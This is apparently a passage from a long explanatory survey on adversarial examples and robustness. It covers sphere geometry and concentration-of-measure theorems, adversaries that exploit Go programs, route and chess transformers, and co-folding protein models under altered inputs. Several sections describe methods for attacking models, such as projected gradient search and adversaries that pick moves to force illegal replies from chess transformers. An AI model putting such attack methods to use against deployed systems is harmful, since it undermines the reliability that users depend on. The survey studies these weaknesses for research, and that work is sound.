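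But the loss of accuracy in today's robust networks doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, adversarial training reduced the error on normal pictures from 0.94% to 0.84%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the trade-off may come from limited capacity, because a network that gives up superposition can store fewer features. If so, Go programs could face a similar trade-off in practice. The nine-round defender did become slightly weaker, though no one has tested whether a larger network would avoid the loss.

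## Two concentric spheres: when rare errors lie close to most inputs

An image classifier can make few errors, even on images with a lot of random noise, and still have an adversarial example close to almost every photograph. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, reproduced this pattern in a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically.

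### A network with no errors in 20 million tests

The problem uses two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Each point is a list of 500 numbers whose squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one. The network takes a point as input and has to classify it as inner or outer. A rule that classifies a point as outer when its distance from the centre is more than 1.15, and as inner otherwise, is always correct.

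Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors. With 95% confidence, its error rate on the inner sphere was therefore below about three in 10 million.

The researchers then used projected gradient descent to search for errors near random points. After each step they moved the point back onto its sphere, so the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

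The random test could have drawn any of these errors, so they can't be explained by some researchers' earlier suggestion that adversarial examples lie outside the region that real data occupy.

With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors, though it could have missed some. With 100 dimensions, the nearest errors were about 0.7 away.

### Concentration of measure

Let $x_1$ be a point's coordinate along any chosen direction through the centre of the inner sphere. The squares of all 500 coordinates add up to 1, so $x_1^2$ averages 1/500, and $x_1$ is typically about 0.045 in size. About 95% of the sphere's points lie within 0.09 of the equator, where $x_1=0$. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a band that narrow would hold only 9% of the points. Because the same is true for every direction, almost all points in 500 dimensions lie close to any equator one chooses,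 which is an example of *concentration of measure*.

Now suppose that a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, and that all its errors lie in a cap around one pole, where $x_1>h$. In high dimensions, $x_1$ roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$, then

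$$\mu\approx 1-\Phi(h\sqrt n),\qquad\text{so}\qquad h\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Most points lie near the equator, so the average distance to the cap is about $h$. With an error rate of one in a million and 500 dimensions, that distance is $4.75/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.21.

A cap is the best case for the classifier. An *isoperimetric inequality*, a theorem about how compact a shape of a given size can be, shows that no other error set of the same size is further from the average point. The formula is therefore an approximate upper limit for every classifier, whatever its design or training:

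| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error, 500 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in $10^{12}$ | 0.31 |
| 1 in $10^{21}$ | 0.43 |

To double the distance from 0.21, a developer would have to reduce the error rate by a factor of about $10^{15}$.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with the distances from inputs to the nearest errors in 60 networks of three designs, trained on different amounts of data. When the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances were close to the maximum the geometry allows, even for a network with 29 million parameters. The errors could therefore be much farther away only if there were far fewer of them.

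### Wrong coefficients, right answers

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose errors they could calculate. It rotates the input to get new coordinates $z_i$, computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2,$$

and answers "outer sphere" if the total is above 1. The network makes no errors if and only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1.

All 500 coefficients ended up in this range when the researchers trained the model on a constant supply of new points. After training on only a million points, it still made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. The paper is inconsistent about the details, giving the number of wrong coefficients as 325 in one place and 394 in another, and the estimated error rate as both $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-11}$.

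An extreme example shows how this is possible. Suppose 250 coefficients are 0.5 and the other 250 are 1.1, so that every one is wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has its squared length split almost equally between the two groups. The total is therefore close to 0.8, which is below 1, so the point is classified correctly. Fewer than one random point in $10^{18}$ would be misclassified. But an attacker can raise the total to 1 by moving a typical point only about 0.36, so that five-sixths of its squared length is in the coordinates with a coefficient of 1.1.

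The wrong coefficients cancel out for random points, but the attacker chooses points for which they don't. A network's errors can similarly cancel out in a tree search.

### Theorems for other kinds of data

Other researchers proved similar results for more general data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered pictures with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, so that each picture is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. They assume that the classifier assigns a given class to at most half of the cube, and that the probability density of pictures in that class never exceeds some number $U$. Then a random picture from the class is either misclassified already or within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a picture with a different label, with probability at least

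$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the pictures are pure random noise, $U=1$, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of them. Spreading that change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour picture alters each value by less than one brightness step.

The result depends heavily on $U$. Suppose the pictures in a class were still random noise but used only the darker half of the brightness range. Their density would be $2^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{45{,}313}$. The theorem would then give no guarantee for changes shorter than about 129, while two random pictures in the full cube are typically 158 apart. Real photographs are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

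Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided the density condition by assuming that a *generator* produces the pictures. It draws $d$ random numbers from a bell curve and turns them into a picture. The generator must be smooth, meaning that if its input moves a distance $t$, the picture moves at most $Lt$. If no class covers more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier

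$$P(\text{a change of size at most } \eta \text{ alters the label})\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

A change of size $2L$ is enough for at least 83% of pictures. If a typical picture has size $\sqrt d$ and $L=1$, this change is 20% of the picture's size when $d=100$ and 2% when $d=10{,}000$. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers must share many of these changes, which may be one reason attacks transfer.

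The most general of the three results comes from Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Their theorem covers any space in which every set containing half of the probability is close to nearly all the rest. If a classifier has a fixed error rate on such a space, even 1%, an attacker can raise it to almost 100% with relatively small changes to the inputs. For example, if the inputs are lists of $n$ independent random symbols, the attacker needs to replace only a number of symbols proportional to $\sqrt n$. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, for lists like these, an attacker can find the changes in reasonable computing time, as long as the original error rate isn't negligible.

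*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adversarial example" used in these theorems. Gilmer, Mahloujifar and their colleagues require the classifier to be wrong about the altered input, so their results don't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Shafahi, Fawzi and their colleagues require only that the label changes. Their results apply even to a perfect classifier, because some inputs must lie near the true boundary between classes, and crossing that boundary should change the label.

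### Whether natural images meet the conditions

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether their limit could explain the fragility of networks that read handwritten digits. They built an imaginary error set containing 1% of the digits by cutting across the direction in which the digits vary most. The average digit was 6.59 away from this set. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest errors only 1.3 away, which is closer than geometry forces them to be.

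An adversarially trained network had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away. The true distance is probably smaller, because the search may have missed closer errors. Even so, adversarial training moved the errors further away without making them rarer, which was impossible for the best networks on the spheres.

Fawzi and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10. Their theorem implies that changes of at most 10% of a picture's size can alter any classifier's label on at least a quarter of the pictures. The changes they found were about 0.2% of the picture's size for an adversarially trained network and about 0.02% for ordinary networks, so most of this fragility comes from the networks rather than from the theorem's limit. The calculation assumes that their generator represents the real pictures well.

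Shafahi and colleagues enlarged pictures of digits to test whether high dimension itself makes classifiers fragile. Replacing every pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels gives a picture four times as many dimensions but no new information. It also doubles the picture's length as a vector, and they proved that the best possible classifier then tolerates changes exactly twice as long. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much more fragile as the digits grew, while adversarially trained ones followed the prediction. CIFAR-10 pictures were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the complexity of the pictures matters more than their dimension.

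*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real data and concluded that it is "not the sole reason" why existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if a large share of the data's probability lies in sets of very small volume. Photographs may well meet this condition, since nearly all arrangements of pixels look like noise.

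Human vision supports the same conclusion. A theorem about every possible classifier also covers people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people see a different object only after large changes to an image, then no smooth generator with very many random inputs can describe natural images. Theorems that apply only to classifiers that make errors are less informative about people, because human judgement usually defines the correct label, so people make almost no errors by that standard.

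### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, moved the focus from the data to the network by asking how much of the space of all possible pictures a network confidently assigns to one class. They started with random noise and changed it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. After repeating this many times, they estimated how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in.

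In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region for one class extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. Real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, a picture of a dog is likely to be near it. In a comparison of 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, but even the most robust networks' regions had far more dimensions than the photographs.

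They support this with a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random picture. The distance is about 22 for a region with few dimensions and 7 for one that uses all 3,072. But 7 is still four times the length of the largest change allowed in the standard CIFAR-10 test, so dimension alone doesn't bring the region close enough.

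It is also uncertain whether the high dimension causes fragility or partly results from it. Each sample starts as noise, so if a network becomes confident after small changes, the samples will still vary in nearly every direction. The photographs in a dataset are also a narrow proxy for what people recognise, which includes cats in drawings and noisy pictures.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses isoperimetric inequalities to prove that convolutional networks with random parameters have adversarial examples. Networks can therefore be vulnerable before training, though this doesn't show that they must still be vulnerable afterward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It also raises the possibility that robust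 classifiers exist but are hard to find.

### Why a robust classifier might be hard to learn

A learner may need much more data to be robust than to be accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes whose members are noisy copies of opposite patterns. For example, one class might have a pattern of 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, with noise of standard deviation 5 added to each input. The other class's pattern has every sign reversed.

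A learner could use a single labelled example as its weights, multiply each number in a new input by the corresponding weight, and add the results. For a new member of the same class, the total is about 10,000, with random variation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. But most of each weight is noise, and the absolute values of the weights add up to about 40,700. An attacker who changes every number in the input by 0.25 can therefore lower the total by more than 10,000, enough to cancel the evidence for the correct class.

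Averaging 100 examples removes most of the noise from the weights. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 2,500, and the random variation is below 600. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for accuracy in this setting, while robustness with any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

The gap depends on the type of data. For patterns in which each input is either +1 or −1, they proved that rounding every input to the nearer value removes the gap, provided the changes are small. This may be why networks become robust more easily on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, than on photographs. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified almost all attacked training pictures correctly but only 47% of attacked test pictures, so more data could help.

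Robustness may also need a larger network. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) summarise theorems showing that a network needs more parameters for its output to change slowly as the input changes. In the best-known result of this kind, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke showed in 2021 that, under certain conditions, fitting $n$ noisy examples with $d$ inputs each takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. Gilmer and colleagues saw a related effect on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. Their simpler network had half the hidden units it needed for a perfect solution, but its estimated error rates were $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one, too low for ordinary testing to reveal that the network was too small.

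Even with enough data and a large enough network, training might not find a robust classifier. Bubeck and other colleagues constructed problems in which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it, but *statistical query* algorithms, a broad family that learns only from approximate averages over the data, can't find it in a reasonable time. Gradient descent is similar, since it follows an average gradient. The difficulty resembles that of learning parity, where the average gradient is almost the same whichever rule is correct. But these problems were designed to be hard, and no one knows whether recognising photographs or judging Go positions is hard in the same way.

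Gradient descent can also move away from a robust solution. Gilmer and colleagues started their simpler network with all 500 coefficients in the correct range and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. The average loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, even when its answers are already right. For a random point, confidence depends mainly on the average coefficient, so individual coefficients can leave the correct range while adding almost nothing to the average loss.

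This bias isn't universal, because the same network reached a perfect solution with unlimited data. Gal Vardi and colleagues (2022) and Spencer Frei and colleagues (2023) later proved that it does occur for certain datasets and simple networks with one hidden layer, where an idealised form of gradient descent arrives at a fragile network even though a robust one of the same type exists.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that does better on the spheres. It groups points by the distances between them and gives a nearly perfect classifier even under attack. Giving each point the label of its nearest neighbour fails, because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to each other.

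### From distance to legal moves

The theorems don't apply directly to Go, and some readers of the research on KataGo have dismissed the spheres as irrelevant to it. The closest theorem is the one for lists of independent symbols, which covers boards where each of the 361 points is empty, black or white at random. If a program misjudges 1% of these boards, a bound that Shafahi and colleagues use for changes to a few pixels shows that an attacker could turn at least 90% of all such boards into errors by changing 50 points or fewer. But real positions are not random, and a Go player can't recolour 50 points.

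What matters in a game is which positions the attacker can reach. Let $E_0$ be the positions, with the attacker to move, that the program misjudges badly enough to lose. For a program that always replies in the same way, the positions from which an attacker can reach $E_0$ grow with each extra move:

$$E_{k+1}=E_k\cup\{s:\text{some legal move from } s \text{, followed by the program's reply, leads into } E_k\}.$$

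This plays the same role as the region within a given distance of an error. On the sphere, that region soon covers nearly the whole surface as the distance grows, wherever the errors are. Go has no such guarantee. A program could misjudge a huge number of positions, but if they all followed an opening move it never plays, no opponent could reach them.

The same combination can occur without that guarantee. Large rings were rare in KataGo's own games, but an adversary that practised against it learned to produce them in almost every game.

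A more important difference is that search can correct the network in Go, so the only errors that matter are positions the program still misjudges after searching. Extra search made these errors fewer or harder to reach for KataGo, but only slowly. On the spheres, making errors rarer also moves them away from most inputs only slowly. The similarity is suggestive, but the slow improvement in Go depends on how far ahead the trap lies, not on the geometry of a sphere.

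In some games, a program can also eliminate errors entirely. A Nim program that applies the nim-sum rule makes none, but no one has a practical equivalent for Go.

The spheres may be more useful for understanding repairs. A repair can make errors much rarer in testing while leaving some within an attacker's reach, as happened with the nine-round defender in Go. But poor generalisation from a few examples would produce the same result, so the Go experiments can't show that anything like concentration is responsible. For classifiers, concentration can even help with repairs. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023), an overview of this research, notes that concentration motivates quick corrections to large trained systems when someone has identified a few errors.

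### When the combination is provable

A proof that an accurate classifier must have errors near most inputs needs three conditions. The classifier must make some errors under the input distribution, most inputs must lie close to any set with the same probability as those errors, and the attacker must be free to make any change up to the required size. Uniformly distributed points on a sphere and long lists of independent symbols meet the second condition. The size of the required change depends on the number of dimensions and the error rate.

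For photographs, the second condition is doubtful, and the measured fragility is far greater than the known limits require. In Go, the attacker can't make arbitrary changes. The combination is still likely in both cases when training rewards average performance, the difficult inputs are too rare to affect that average much, and an attacker can practise against a fixed system. These conditions make a weakness likely to survive training and likely to be found, but estimating how often an attack will succeed requires attacking the system itself.

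## Route, chess and protein models given unusual inputs

Even when nobody is attacking it, a predictor can receive inputs that its training data hardly cover. A closed road forces a driver off the usual route, and a drug developer may want to study a protein that doesn't exist in nature. Researchers have tested models of taxi routes, chess games and protein structures on such inputs. The models had excellent scores on ordinary inputs, and anyone who understood the underlying rules could have handled the unusual ones.

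### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as north or southwest. The models learned to predict the next item in the list without being given a map.

The researchers created three sets of training routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. On new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time.

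The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with another legal one, chosen either at random or because the model rated it least likely. They always left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% random | 10% random | 75% random | 75% least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
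| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 51% |

The shortest-path training routes average a little under 40 moves. If the test routes are similar, a 1% chance of a detour at each move means that just under a third of them will have at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

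A driver who knows the city only needs the current intersection and the destination to continue after a detour. Vafa and colleagues tested models for this ability by taking two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, then checking whether each model allowed the same continuations after both. A perfect model would score 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

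High accuracy on single moves can hide this failure. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

### Impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations, kept the real intersections, and added a false street only when no real street could explain a move. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

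A few random errors could also produce false streets, so the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map from the model's routes.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, give the strongest explanation of the impossible streets that doesn't imply a faulty map. They concluded that the random-walk model contains an accurate map but sometimes loses track of its position. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the model's current position from its activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activations to place the model at a different intersection, its next move was correct for the new position in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they tested.

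The model stores thousands of intersections in superposition, as overlapping directions. On unfamiliar routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and interference can make the signal for another intersection stronger. The model then favours moves that are legal at that other intersection. Most of these errors are harmless, because intersections with overlapping directions tend to allow the same moves.

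Beckmann and colleagues point out that the map test used long journeys, with the origin and destination typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Positions at least 60 moves into a journey with at least 20 still to go made up only 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes, but 5.4% in the test. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, since Vafa and colleagues report similar maps when they drew the journeys from the training distribution.

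When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of long journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in their version of the detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Some of the random-walk model's failures therefore come from losing track of its position, but it still fails many detours with this correction.

The explanation fits the other two models much less well. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in a model trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in one trained on the noisy version. Both models almost always failed the detour test.

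### Chess models and illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested 24 small transformers trained on lists of chess moves. They call a model *sound* if it never predicts an illegal continuation of a legal game. Each model played Black against an adversary that made only legal moves. Games began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's training data. The adversary succeeded if the model made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over.

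The strongest adversary looks one reply ahead. If $s$ is the game so far and $M(b\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the model gives to reply $b$ after White's move $a$, the adversary plays

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\text{ legal}}\ \max_{b\text{ illegal}}\ M(b\mid s,a).$$

Another adversary picks the move that makes a *probe* most wrong. The probe is a small classifier that predicts the positions of the pieces from the model's activations. Of the remaining three adversaries, one plays the move the model rates least likely, one plays a random move, and one plays the move the model rates most likely.

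The table gives the success rates against models trained only to predict the next part of a move. In the last column, 60 random legal moves replace the familiar opening.

| White's choice of move | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | 16 million human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 99.6% | 97.2% | 38–39% | 86.4% |
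| Makes the probe most wrong | 88.6% | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Rated least likely by the model | 94.6% | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Random | 95.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Rated most likely by the model | 41.9% | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |

More training data made the models harder to attack, but the strongest adversary still beat the model trained on 10 million random games almost every time. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiments with a second transformer design and found it even less sound. The strongest adversary succeeded against the version trained on human games 65.9% of the time.

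These totals combine two kinds of error, illegal moves and false endings. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. Illegal moves occurred in 25.6% of games under the least-likely-move attack, 13.4% under the probe attack, 9.3% under random play and 6.0% under the most-likely-move attack. For random play and the least-likely-move attack, the two kinds of error add up to 25.7% and 29.3%, much less than the totals in the table. Failures in very long games may account for the rest, because many of the models suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data.

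### False reassurance from weak adversaries

On ordinary games it had not seen, the model trained on human games made legal moves 99.85% of the time. At that rate, a player making 35 moves would make an illegal one in about 5% of games. The weaker attacks, the probe attack and the least-likely-move attack, succeeded in 6% to 7% of games, so a tester who used only these might conclude that the model is nearly sound and that hostile play hardly matters.

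The probe attack is weak because the probe and the model's move predictions depend on largely separate parts of the activations. Balogh and Jelasity could mislead the probe without causing an illegal move. The other attack, which Vafa and colleagues had used for their detours, chooses the least likely move. It succeeded less often than random play in every column of the table. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that choosing this move adds little because most unlikely moves are essentially random to the model.

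Familiar openings also made the chess model look less exploitable. With random openings, which put it in unfamiliar positions from the start, the strongest adversary's success rate more than doubled. Balogh and Jelasity think that after a familiar opening the model keeps returning to the kinds of position it knows, because human games taught it to concentrate on a few good moves. Similarly, KataGo's own play kept large rings out of its training games.

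These models may fail because nobody taught them the rules. A model trained only on the moves people chose can't easily distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. Balogh and Jelasity therefore trained other models to give every legal move equal probability. Random play still beat the version trained on human games 91.4% of the time. But its games lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening, compared with 50 for the ordinary model, so many of its failures probably came after the 150-move limit.

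Game length also complicates the comparison between random and human training data. Against random play, the model trained on 10 million random games averaged 107 moves after the opening, about twice as many as the model trained on human games, so it had more chances to make a mistake and exceeded the length limit more often.

### The same chess position after a transformation

General-purpose language models can also give different scores to equivalent chess positions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score positions in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. They then transformed each position in ways that should leave its score the same or only change its sign. For example, rotating a board without pawns by 180 degrees doesn't change who is winning if castling is no longer possible.

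The researchers counted two scores as consistent if they differed by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a bishop or knight. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the 500 rotated pairs. The models often gave no score for rotated positions because they misclassified them as illegal, and 818 of their answers wrongly reported more than one king on the same side.

The models did better on the other transformations: mirroring the board, swapping the colours, and replacing standard chess notation with a description in words. Among pairs in which both positions received an ordinary score, 13.0% to 40.9% were inconsistent, depending on the model.

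The models may have failed on rotated boards more because they misread the notation than because they lack chess skill. The notation lists the board row by row, and rotation puts White's pieces where Black's usually appear. Hu and colleagues made the original positions by playing random moves and removing all the pawns, so the positions were unusual even before rotation. But the models declined to score only 355 of the original positions, compared with 1,367 after rotation, so odd positions alone don't explain the failures. Five of the six models also answered without written reasoning.

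Conventional chess engines can fail similar tests when they search only a few moves ahead. Hu and colleagues cite research in which Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched further ahead.

### Drug molecules in altered binding sites

A *co-folding model* predicts the joint structure of a protein and a smaller molecule attached to it, such as a drug. The best known is AlphaFold3. On a standard benchmark, it places about 81% of molecules within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their measured position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. If the user specifies the *binding site*, the pocket where the molecule attaches, AlphaFold3 gets about 93% right, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a conventional physics-based program.

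Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, reported these scores and then tested whether the predictions depend on the forces that hold a molecule in place. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed every amino acid in contact with ATP in three ways:

- In the removal test, they replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which takes away most of the attraction.
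- In the packing test, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket.
- In the inversion test, they gave each position an amino acid with very different properties.

In the removal test, AlphaFold3 and three similar models placed ATP in essentially the same way as before. In the packing test, two of the models left ATP entirely inside the filled pocket, and the other two moved it but kept it near the original site. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. In the inversion test, the models also kept ATP in the original site.

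The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on a complex that was not in the data, the enzyme MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule. Three of the four models again placed the molecule in almost the same position however the researchers altered the pocket. The fourth placed the molecule incorrectly even in the unaltered protein.

A larger test of AlphaFold3 applied the same changes to 285 complexes. After each kind of change, more than half of the molecules that the model had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. The model's confidence score did little to identify these cases. Among predictions scoring above 80, 78% were correct before the changes, and 42% to 52% still matched the original position afterwards.

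### Whether the altered proteins are a fair test

Enzymes that match CDK2 everywhere except in a disrupted ATP pocket rarely, if ever, occur in nature. For the proteins in the training data, it works very well to place ATP in the usual site whenever a protein resembles an ATP-binding enzyme. The failure of this rule on such an artificial protein doesn't mean that predictions for natural proteins are wrong.

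Masters and colleagues also inferred what should happen from physical principles rather than measuring the altered proteins in a laboratory. The removal test is the most open to doubt, because smaller amino acids leave room for the molecule. The packing test is more convincing, since two atoms can't occupy the same space.

A co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere, which could bias it toward a familiar pocket, but it can also put the molecule outside that pocket. When Masters and colleagues altered a sugar to fit its pocket less well, one model moved it out after the first change. AlphaFold3 moved it out only gradually, as the changes accumulated.

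*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predicted structures with measured ones. It reports that AlphaFold3 and a newer model, Boltz-2, have limited accuracy in predicting how much a change to one amino acid deforms a protein, especially when the change has a strong effect. This task differs from placing a drug, but the result supports the concern that the models respond too little to altered proteins.

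Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, gives a more favourable account of Boltz-2. A co-folding model starts from random noise and can generate many structures for the same protein. A shape that it generates with probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ attempts to appear once. To reach rare shapes sooner, Hasyim repeatedly altered the noise and favoured results that led to them, then corrected for this preference to recover the model's original probabilities. The results included physically reasonable changes of shape, but Boltz-2 assigned too much probability to shapes close to those in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and has also memorised training data.

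Such models can still be useful in drug discovery. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites earlier studies in which researchers searched for new drug-like molecules using structures from AlphaFold2, AlphaFold3's predecessor. They found about as many molecules as they did with experimental structures, and of similar quality. But AlphaFold2 supplied only the protein structure, and a separate program placed the molecules, so the studies' success doesn't refute the objection to co-folding.

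### Accurate models and superhuman models

None of the route or chess models has been shown to be superhuman. Ordinary route-finding software gives the shortest path every time, and a person who knows the rules of chess seldom makes an illegal move. On average, the language models' evaluations differed from Stockfish's by 330 to 736 centipawns (3.3 to 7.36 pawns).

AlphaFold3 has a stronger claim to superhuman performance, because it outperforms the programs specialists used before. But the benchmark only compares programs, and no one has tested AlphaFold3 against people. AlphaFold3's score may also overstate how well it handles new proteins. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, a study of drug targets on the surface of cells, notes continuing concerns that the benchmark overlaps with the training data.

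### Coverage without an opponent

The Manhattan data has 4,580 intersections, which gives about 21 million combinations of current intersection and destination. The shortest-path training set had 120 million items, or about six per combination. These were not spread evenly, but many detours must have led to combinations that appeared in other training routes. The training set did not include routes that reached those combinations by a detour. Training data can therefore cover a situation well but omit most of the ways to reach it.

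Random walks supply much more of this variety. The model trained on noisy shortest paths was much larger than the one trained on plain shortest paths and had about 14 times as much data, but it handled detours no better. The random-walk model was the same size as the noisy-path model and had less than three times as much data, but it did far better. The kind of route probably mattered more than the amount of data. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games handled forced moves much better than one trained on championship games.

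In chess, random training games did not have this effect. Even from random openings, the model trained on human games resisted almost every attack better than the model trained on 10 million random games did from familiar openings. The only exception was the most-likely-move attack. This comparison is uncertain because game length and data size also differed. Chess also has far too many positions for random games to cover them as thoroughly as random walks can cover Manhattan.

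When no opponent is choosing the inputs, the harm depends on how often unusual ones occur. Suppose a route model fails on 1% of normal journeys and on every journey with a detour. If one journey in 1,000 has a detour, the model fails on about 1.1% of all journeys. If roadworks raise that to one in five, it fails on about 21%, even though the model hasn't changed.

In drug development, users often choose unusual inputs because they most want to learn about new proteins and molecules. They can run the packing test on their own target without measuring a new structure. If the model still puts the molecule in the same place after they fill the pocket, the original placement is weaker evidence that the model took the pocket's chemistry into account.

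## Whether reasoning lets a system notice and correct its own blind spots

A Go program such as KataGo can only evaluate positions and search through them. Language models can approach a problem in other ways, and the optimistic argument is that this could let them notice and correct their own blind spots.

Suppose a model has learned the running count of liberties that fails on rings. If it can also reason in general terms, it might notice that the count keeps rising as it goes round the group. It could then write a short program that marks each stone it has visited and counts each empty point once, and remember not to trust its first impression of a ring in future. The model would still have blind spots, but an opponent could exploit each one only a few times.

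To correct a blind spot, a system must detect that something is wrong, locate the error, have another method that works, and retain the correction. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures versions of the first three separately. All four are necessary, so if each succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, the system recovers from only about 41% of its errors.

Most of the evidence comes from *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

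### Research mathematics and disturbed problems

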